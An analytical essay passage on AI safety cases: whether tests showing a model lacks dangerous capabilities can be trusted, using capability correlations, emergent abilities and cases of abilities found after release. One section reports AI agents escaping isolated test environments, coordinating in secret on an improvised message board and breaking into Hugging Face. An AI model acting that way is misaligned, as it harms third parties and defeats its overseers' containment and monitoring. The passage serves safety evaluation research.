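The demand scales held up better on unfamiliar benchmarks than the alternatives. A predictor based on the words in the question fell to an AUROC of 0.48 on those benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. Microsoft puts the accuracy on new tasks at about 88%, but that figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar ones.

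This approach appeals to developers because someone can rate the demands of a dangerous task from a description, without running it. If the task demands far more than the model's level on some scale, that is a more specific reason to expect failure than a low general score.

The column for unfamiliar benchmarks is the closest to what a developer would need, and there the method did worst on the reasoning models, which were the most capable in the study. For o1, the predictor rated a randomly chosen failure as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen success 29% of the time. Zhou and colleagues, who published a version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026, attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Even at level 5, the best models succeeded with a probability well above zero, so the questions didn't reach the point where those models reliably fail, which an inability argument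 has to locate. The scales also covered only text, and most of the questions were far shorter than a serious attack. Harder questions and more scales could fix much of this.

### Two jobs in one laboratory

Results from real work look less orderly than results from benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how well the company's coding agents did the research tasks its staff gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from 1 August to 18 October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

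The serving code and the monitoring are both technical jobs at the same AI company, and a capability profile might well list them as one skill. A reviewer who tested only the serving code and assumed the rest of the work was similar would have underestimated performance on the monitoring by 54 percentage points, and underestimating is the dangerous error in an inability argument.

The gap is good evidence that capabilities are uneven but weaker evidence that they are unpredictable. A correlation measures whether models that do better at one task also do better at the other, regardless of how hard each task is on average. If every new model improved at both jobs in step, the correlation could be close to 1 while the gap stayed at 54 points. A reviewer who had watched several earlier models do both jobs could allow for the usual gap. No model has done a catastrophic task, so there are no such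 records for one, and the reviewer would have to estimate its difficulty from something else.

The two jobs weren't matched for length or difficulty either, and staff chose what to hand over. In OpenAI's figures over time, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI similarly cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned in the meantime. Taken at face value, though, these figures slightly support predictability, since success on the shorter and longer tasks rose together.

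### The dispute over sudden abilities

A correlation measured on today's models also has limited use if new abilities appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues argued that some do. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and they gave examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

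Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has *L* parts, the model gets each part right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if every part is right. The score is then

$$p^L$$

For an answer with 50 parts, the score is 0.5% when *p* is 90%, about 8% when *p* is 95%, and about 61% when *p* is 99%. The score seems to jump even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the sharp jumps turned into gradual improvement.

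Ruan and colleagues added evidence that some of the jumps can be predicted. They used many models from different families, which filled in the gaps between the few sizes that a single developer trains. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and small models were enough to predict where the curve would rise.

So the claim that such jumps are unpredictable in principle looks too strong, but they can still be hard to predict in practice, which matters a good deal for safety cases. Attacks are usually scored as all or nothing, since a break-in that gets 49 of its 50 steps right may achieve nothing. If testers measure only complete attacks, they get a row of zeros, which gives them almost no information about where the success rate will rise. They can see the danger approaching if they measure the individual steps, but to do that they need to know what the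 steps are.

### Transfer in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example of a dangerous skill that developed alongside others. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for its security skills, which had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix security flaws in critical software.

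Anthropic's own tests suggest how large the change was. The company regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash they cause on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next).

| Severity of crash | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | Roughly 250 to 275 | 595 |
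| Tier 3 | 1 | A handful at tiers 3 and 4 |
| Tier 4 | 0 | |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

This is close to the graded scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues recommended, and it gave only a partial warning. Mild crashes slightly more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. Someone who knew only about the increase in mild crashes would have expected a better model, but probably not ten takeovers. The takeovers were also so rare that, if they were scattered at random, a test on 500 of the 7,000 entry points would have found none of them about half the time.

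If Anthropic's account is right, it is evidence for the deep view of the general factor. It also means a developer can't argue that its model lacks a dangerous skill because nobody trained it for one. Outsiders can't fully check the account, since the training data isn't public. A model that was "not explicitly trained" for a skill may also have had a good deal of related practice. A model that learns to fix bugs sees many security flaws, so coding may be a large part of the security skill.

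Other tests also indicate that the gain was real and varied by task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are working attacks on a known flaw. Developing an exploit is a separate skill from finding the flaw, and an attacker needs both. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join them into complete attacks.

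### Could much smaller models do the same?

Several security researchers disputed how special the model was. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models with published weights recovered much of the same analysis when given the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort concluded that security ability is very jagged and doesn't rise smoothly with model size. On this view, the system of tools and expertise around the model is what counts. Fort's company, AISLE, sells such a system.

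How much help the small models had makes a large difference. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes an attempt to repeat the result with three levels of help:

- Given the whole file, no model found the flaw correctly.
- Given only the function that contained the flaw, some came closer, but none found it reliably.
- Given a precise description of how the flaw worked, the models found it reliably.

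Confirming a flaw that someone has described is much easier than discovering it. AISLE's *System Over Model* concedes that the first experiment had supplied the right code and context, and it presents a harder test in which a simple program scans an entire codebase without being told where to look. In repeated tests, the program detected one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system, with models that use as few as 3.6 billion parameters at a time. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

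Small models therefore seem able to find at least some of these flaws when good software directs them. That doesn't show that they can build the exploits, and The Decoder notes that the reports on small models don't rule out Mythos being better at that. The two skills appear to be only loosely linked. A general index would place a model of that size far below the frontier. That placement is a fair guide to whether the model can build a complete attack, but it would have been a poor guide to whether it could find the FreeBSD flaw.

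The same pattern appears among the best models with published weights. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, in February. On another kind of test, it performed only about as well as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, in November 2025. Using the narrow tasks to predict performance on the other test would have overestimated the model. That is a safe mistake, but the same method could underestimate the next model.

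### What a correlation is worth

A simple calculation shows how closely scores on the proxy task must track scores on the target task, the dangerous one that nobody can run, before a margin means much. Scores here are in standard deviations from the average model. If a model scores 1 on the proxy task and danger begins at 2 on the target task, there seems to be a margin of one standard deviation.

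If the scores on the two tasks follow a bell curve jointly, with correlation *ρ*, then the model's expected score on the target is *ρ*, and the typical error around it is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The chance that the model is over the line is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{2-\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With a correlation of 0.95 the expected score is 0.95 and the typical error is 0.31, so the line is 3.36 typical errors away and the chance is about 0.04%. With a correlation of 0.6 the expected score is lower, at 0.6, but the typical error grows to 0.8. The line is then only 1.75 typical errors away, and the chance is about 4%, a hundred times higher.

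| Correlation | Source of the figure | Chance of being over the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Invented, for a very close proxy | 0.04% |
| 0.79 | Epoch AI, tests in the same category | 2.4% |
| 0.73 | Epoch AI, all pairs of tests | 3.2% |
| 0.68 | Epoch AI, tests in different categories | 3.6% |
| 0.60 | Invented, for a looser proxy | 4.0% |
| 0.56 | Burnell and colleagues, average | 4.1% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the closest proxies. Lowering the correlation from 0.95 to 0.79 multiplies the risk by about sixty, while lowering it from 0.79 to 0.56 less than doubles it. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even risk is 1%. To get below that with this margin, a developer would need a correlation of about 0.88, which is higher than any measured figure in the table.

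A wider margin can make up for a weaker correlation, but it has to be much wider. With a correlation of 0.6, bringing the chance back down to 0.04% would take a margin of more than three standard deviations instead of one. The model would have to score about 1.15 standard deviations below the average model on the proxy, which few developers could claim of a new flagship.

Adding more proxies helps less than one might hope. Suppose every pair of tasks, including the target, has a correlation of 0.6. The best combination of *k* proxies then has a correlation with the target of

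$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36k}{1+0.6(k-1)}}$$

Five proxies together reach a correlation of about 0.73 with the dangerous task, and adding more can't raise it above 0.77. Additional tests better measure what all the tasks have in common, but not what is specific to the dangerous one. The developer needs a proxy that resembles the dangerous task more closely to measure that.

The formula can mislead when the correlation is zero. It gives a 2.3% chance that the model is over the line, lower than at a correlation of 0.6, even though the test is useless in that case. The 2.3% is just the assumed share of all models that are over the line, and a developer's newest and strongest model is hardly a random draw from all models.

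*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has a true unit, so equal steps in a score needn't be equal steps in ability. The standard deviation used here also depends on which models are compared. If someone adds a dozen old, weak models, the standard deviation grows and the same model sits closer to the average, even though the model hasn't changed.

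### Peaks that a good factor can miss

The bell curve is the most doubtful assumption in the calculation, because it makes large surprises extremely rare. Suppose the curve is right 99% of the time, but in the other 1% of cases something about the training raises the target skill by two standard deviations. With an underlying correlation of 0.95, the chance that the model is over the line rises from 0.04% to about 1%, while the measured correlation falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. A reviewer who measured 0.93 and trusted the bell curve would put the chance at about 0.3%, less than a third of the true figure.

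An inability argument is about one model and one task, but correlations and the share of variation that a general factor explains are averages over many models and tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains Epoch AI's general index, which combines 39 benchmarks and places models and tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty. If each benchmark carries equal weight, one accounts for less than 3% of the variation, so a general factor could miss it completely and still explain 97% of the total. Epoch AI found that the index fits some of its benchmarks much worse than others, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a lowest of 0.46.

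Some skills can't show up in the factor. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the demand scales, points out that factor analysis works from differences between models, so it won't produce a factor for an ability that nearly every model of a generation lacks. This matters little for human abilities, which are stable, but the population of AI models changes every few months. Before April 2026, every model for which Anthropic has published crash test results had zero complete takeovers. Those results could not have shown a correlation with coding, reasoning or anything else, and the first model to score above zero would have been the one whose safety was in question.

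A developer can look for peaks more directly by predicting each of a new model's scores from the rest of the table and investigating the tests on which the model does far better than predicted. For example, a surprisingly good result at finding flaws would be a reason to test exploit-building before relying on a low general score. This takes little extra work because the developer already has the scores, but it can only reveal peaks in skills that some test in the table measures.

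## Capabilities discovered after testing or release

People keep discovering what a model can do for as long as they use it, well after its developer has finished testing. Sometimes they find an ability that testers had concluded the model lacked, and sometimes one that nobody had tested for. If this happens often, a conclusion that a model lacks an ability should be treated as valid only for a limited time. Four discoveries between 2022 and 2026 show several ways abilities can be found late, although fewer of them overturned a conclusion of inability than one might expect.

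### One sentence in a prompt

In early 2022, even very large language models did poorly on problems that take several steps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer. They tested this in April and May, mainly on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had released earlier that year. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers fed that reasoning back to it and asked for the final answer. They didn't retrain the model or show it any examples.

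| Test | Plain question | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| AddSub (simple arithmetic) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The usual ways of getting more out of a model would have missed most of this. The model got only 33.8% on MultiArith with eight solved examples in the prompt, and 93.0% when those examples also showed the reasoning. Wei and colleagues had already published that technique, and Kojima and colleagues added the finding that the examples were largely unnecessary.

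Fine-tuning, which Clymer and colleagues rely on to confirm that a failure is real, didn't do better either. An earlier team fine-tuned GPT-3 and scored 33% on GSM8K, while text-davinci-002 scored 40.7% with one sentence added to the prompt. The two scores come from different versions of GPT-3, which may explain part of the gap. The fine-tuned score rose to 55% when a second model picked the best answer.

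Some of the apparent gains had little to do with reasoning. One test asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. The model scored 12.8% on the plain question, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Rewording the request for the answer raised the score to 53.8% with no reasoning. The model had evidently been giving answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't use.

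### Chess in the right notation

OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. Carlini explained that week that the model was designed just to write English text, but people discovered that it could play chess at roughly the level of a skilled human. A user reported the finding on the day of the release and put the model's Elo rating, a measure based on results against other players, at about 1,800. That is better than roughly 79% of players on Lichess, a popular chess site.

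The same user had earlier tried to get GPT-4 to about 1,000 and given up. The user had tried long prompts, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4 still lost badly to a program that looks only one move ahead. This was a fairly serious elicitation effort by ordinary standards. But GPT-4 was a chat model, trained to hold a conversation, whereas the instruct model would continue an unfinished game record.

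Willison (2024) suggests a likely reason the notation mattered. GPT-4's original training data included chess games written as lists of moves, and only games by players rated 1,800 or higher. If the instruct model was trained on similar data, prompting it with a list of moves would have been the natural way to bring out what it had learned. Willison also describes experiments published more than a year after the first discovery. Giving the model three examples of good input and output greatly improved its play, and having it repeat the whole game before each move also helped.

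The gap in chess performance between GPT-4 and the instruct model came partly from illegal moves. A forum post by Rauno reports that such moves caused many of GPT-4's losses to the instruct model, which suggests that GPT-4 sometimes lost track of the board. Other companies' models showed no comparable gap between chat versions and their base models, so a tester couldn't have learned about this gap by studying another model family.

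People who were looking for hidden skill also set the figure too low. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that ChatGPT could play at around 1,000 if prompted correctly. A later note at the top of the post says that it is out of date and understates the ability, citing the instruct model's 1,800 to 2,000. Under the Elo formula, a player rated *A* should take this share of the points against a player rated *B*:

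$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(B-A)/400}}$$

A player rated 1,000 can expect to score about 1% of the points against one rated 1,800. The correction concerns a model related to the one in the original post, but anyone who used the first figure to judge how well OpenAI's models could play chess would have greatly underestimated them.

### A counterexample anyone can check

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch page describes the model's performance in software engineering, office work, vision, memory and biology, as well as tests of its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Forty days after the release, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open in its modern form since 1939. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had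 suggested the question.

The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. At each point, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space nearby. The conjecture was that if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can always be run backwards. Fable's map takes three numbers and returns three:

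$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it is impossible to tell from the output alone which point it came from. The first is easy to check mentally because *x* and *y* are zero, so every term except *z* vanishes.

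The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" and explains why finding the map was so much harder. The determinant for a map of this degree would normally be a polynomial with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map. Checking took less than a day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in the proof checker Isabelle on 20 July, after others had already done so in Lean.

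Fable needed only one success to refute the conjecture, whether it found the map on its first attempt or its thousandth. On a benchmark of a hundred open problems, the same achievement would have scored 1%. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, told Mashable that a single counterexample matters much less than a proof would have, since it teaches people little about why the conjecture fails. That is a fair complaint about mathematics, but an attacker does not need to learn anything from a working attack. As with the counterexample, a successful cyberattack is often easy to recognise, and failed attempts do not count against it.

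No tester had said that Fable couldn't do this, so the discovery didn't contradict an earlier judgement. A news article published two days later, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), reported the view of Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London that AI could not yet produce a delicate proof of some 150 pages, because models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding steps. Four months later Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard may have been right about the models available in July, since the proof took months of expert guidance and Anthropic had released newer models by then. But a developer who had relied on his judgement in a safety case would have needed to replace it within four months.

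### Twelve hundred agents

OpenAI made the fourth discovery itself, in models it had built. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and released it generally on 9 July. It rated the model High in cybersecurity but below Critical, the top level in its framework. To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. Sol had large amounts of computation and a set-up that could pursue many lines of investigation at once over several days. It found promising flaws and parts of attacks but never built a complete attack of the required severity. According to the system card, its main weakness was in judging which leads deserved more work.

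In July, agents in a separate OpenAI hacking test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. A joint investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

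Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and the company made the connection the next day. There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, and acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what it meant.

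On one reading, the incident shows that OpenAI's tests had missed something, because they measured what a model could do and not what hundreds of copies could do together. OpenAI concluded that pooling their work amplified the agents' capabilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes two experts who thought the result met the definition of Critical: Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog. Johnson added that the wording leaves room for dispute, because the definition requires attacks "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether these qualified.

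An invented example shows how much pooling can add. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of solving any given step. One agent working alone completes the attack one time in a million. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them completes it is still only about 0.07%. But if an agent that solves a step passes the solution to everyone else, the group needs only one success at each step, and its chance is

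$$\left(1-0.99^{700}\right)^3\approx 99.7\%$$

A tester could run a single agent 700 times without seeing it succeed, while a group of 700 agents would almost certainly succeed. The group's advantage is smaller in practice, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places.

OpenAI's tests did allow for some group work, though. The set-up it used to rule out Critical supported many parallel investigations, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a mode in which the model hands parts of a job to other agents. The company also warned there that no benchmark threshold can account for every use of a model or every tool people might pair with it. The tests did not cover a large group of agents that formed without permission, across tasks that were supposed to be separate.

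The other reading is that the agents' skills were no surprise and the failure lay in their behaviour and OpenAI's containment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, argues that several benchmarks had already implied that leading models with their safeguards off could carry out such an attack. AISI had found that Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems, although it solved only 19 of the 197 challenges in the company's hardest set.

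On 7 August OpenAI repeated that it had assessed Sol as High rather than Critical, and later that month it gave a revised version of Sol the same rating, according to the OpenAI system card. The definition of High already covers a model that automates entire attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. If Hugging Face was such a target, the attack was roughly what a High model should be able to do.

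The second reading seems better supported as far as skill is concerned. The incident is also weaker evidence about Sol than the headlines suggested. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and an unreleased internal model for most of the rest. Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models involved had met the Critical standard, and the company didn't answer directly. So it may well be that Sol's rating was right and the internal model was above the threshold.

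The first reading is still right that a rating for "the model" omits how many copies will run and whether they can share what they learn. A safety case could state both. Nobody would have noticed the omission from the test scores either. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI found that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores, so someone who looked only at the results would have seen a list of tasks the models couldn't do.

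### What kept each ability out of sight

| Discovery | Main cause | Who found it | Delay | What would have found it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | New method | Researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google | Months | Thinking of the method |
| Chess | Changed format | Users | Less than a day | Trying an unfinished game |
| Jacobian counterexample | Wide use | A mathematician at Anthropic | 40 days | Asking about that problem |
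| Hugging Face break-in | Many agents together | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Under two weeks after Sol's general release | Monitoring the tests |

These labels simplify a little. The sentence added to a prompt was a change of format as well as a new method. "Wide use" fits the counterexample only loosely, since Alpöge worked for the developer and could in principle have asked before the release. It mattered more that someone with the right training asked a question that wasn't on any list of tests.

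Changed formats are the easiest of the four causes to deal with, because a tester can present the same task in several ways with little extra work. Testing agents in groups is more expensive and, as OpenAI found, more dangerous, but a developer can at least plan for it. New methods are harder to deal with, because a developer can't test for something nobody has thought of. The developer can rely only on the safety margin, which would have had to be 61 percentage points on MultiArith.

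Once a model is widely used, millions of people ask it a wider range of questions than any test team can. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained its security skills without training aimed at them, which suggests that developers also can't predict a model's capabilities from what they intended to train.

### Correct verdicts make no news

A defender of inability arguments can object that these cases are memorable because they were surprising. People rarely write about a model that fails a test and still can't do the task months later. The four examples therefore don't show how often testers are wrong, which could be half of the time or once in a thousand.

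The objection is sound, and it also applies within the cases. People who cite Kojima and colleagues usually give the MultiArith result, a gain of 61 points. Across their twelve tests, the median gain was about 20 points, and on two tests the added sentence slightly lowered scores. None of the four discoveries clearly refuted a written inability argument, either. The early reasoning results were low scores with no safety claim attached, the chess verdict was one person's opinion of a different model, nobody had ruled out the counterexample, and the rating of Sol may have been correct.

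To measure how often verdicts of inability are wrong, instead of relying on anecdotes, researchers would have to collect a set of dated verdicts, record how hard the testers had tried, and recheck each verdict later with better methods. If they rechecked 30 verdicts and all of them held, they could say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate was below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1%, roughly the break-even risk when a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, would take about 300 verdicts with no reversals.

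Such a count would probably also be too low. Suppose testers conclude 100 times that a model lacks an ability, and ten of those conclusions are wrong. If people later discover only four of the ten hidden abilities, the error rate will appear to be 4% instead of 10%. Abilities can stay hidden because nobody tries the right prompt before the developer retires the model, or because the person who finds a dangerous ability would rather not publish it. The known cases can therefore mislead in both directions, since they leave out undiscovered reversals and the striking ones get too much attention.

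How much a developer can infer from a lack of reports after release depends on the capability. METR reasonably relied on months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without reports that it had automated an important field of research, because that would be hard to miss. The absence of reports that a model can help with a covert attack is much weaker evidence, because a successful attacker has a strong reason to hide which tools they used.

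The Hugging Face incident gives the defender some further support. Epoch AI argues that anyone who had followed the benchmarks should have expected leading models to have the skills, so the break-in surprised mainly people who hadn't. Epoch AI made this argument after the event, when it is easy to pick out the evidence that pointed the right way, but that evidence was available before the break-in and suggested that the models had the ability.

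### What a slow release can catch

A developer that expects surprises can release a model in stages, first to a few partners and then more widely, and watch what people do with it. OpenAI's preview of Sol lasted 13 days. That would have been long enough to discover the chess skill if one of the partners played chess. It would have been too short for a discovery that took 40 days, and it could not have shown what the model could do with a method that nobody had invented yet.

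The number of users limits a preview as much as its length does. If a dangerous ability turns up in one session out of a million, a preview with 100,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of producing it even once. A general release with ten million sessions would almost certainly produce it, probably about ten times, but by then everyone has access to the model. A small preview will therefore usually reveal common surprises but is likely to miss rare ones. Choosing partners with varied expertise would help more than extending the preview by a week.

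Monitoring can detect what a preview misses, as long as the developer keeps records and can act on them. Anthropic requires all traffic for Fable 5 and similar models to be retained for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It can also withdraw a model it hosts, as it temporarily did with Fable 5. But if a new misuse comes to light on day 40, the developer has normally deleted the traffic from the first ten days and can't check whether the misuse occurred then.

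Staged release to customers doesn't address the period before release, when the developer's own staff run the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't using them on the hacking test. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at Sol's level or above use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

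That is an improvement, but a monitor's performance on an incident its designers have studied probably overstates how well it will do on the next one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, relays a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, that the logs were so large that the team had to use AI models to read them, and that the models' analyses often missed key details or were wrong. Kahn also notes that OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. Monitoring also depends on somebody recognising what a warning means. In May a team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages for one another, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it in July.

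### Once the weights are public

Neither measure works after a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't see what people do with their own copies or return to an earlier stage of the release. The copies don't change, but the prompts, tools and other agents that people can combine with them keep improving.

Arriving later gives open models some protection. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety cites an AISI finding that the best open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill, down from six to ten months in 2025. The chess skill, the counterexample and the break-in were all discovered in less time than that. If people have used a closed model of similar ability for half a year, its developer has probably already seen many of the surprises, and the open model's developer can test for them.

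How much this helps depends on whether the two models have similar capability profiles, and uneven capabilities make that doubtful. OpenAI's instruct model could play chess well when comparable models from other companies couldn't, so watching those companies' models would have given no warning. The delay may also shrink further, and Epoch AI thinks recent jumps in closed models' abilities make it hard to say how long open ones will take to catch up. According to the newsletter, developers also often publish open models without comparable safety testing.

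A developer could create a similar delay by hosting a model for several months before publishing the weights. It could then find unexpected capabilities through ordinary use while it was still able to respond to them. This would not protect against a method that appears after publication, and such a method may work on many models. The sentence that raised GPT-3's score on MultiArith also raised the score of PaLM, a much larger model from Google, from 25.5% to 66.1%.
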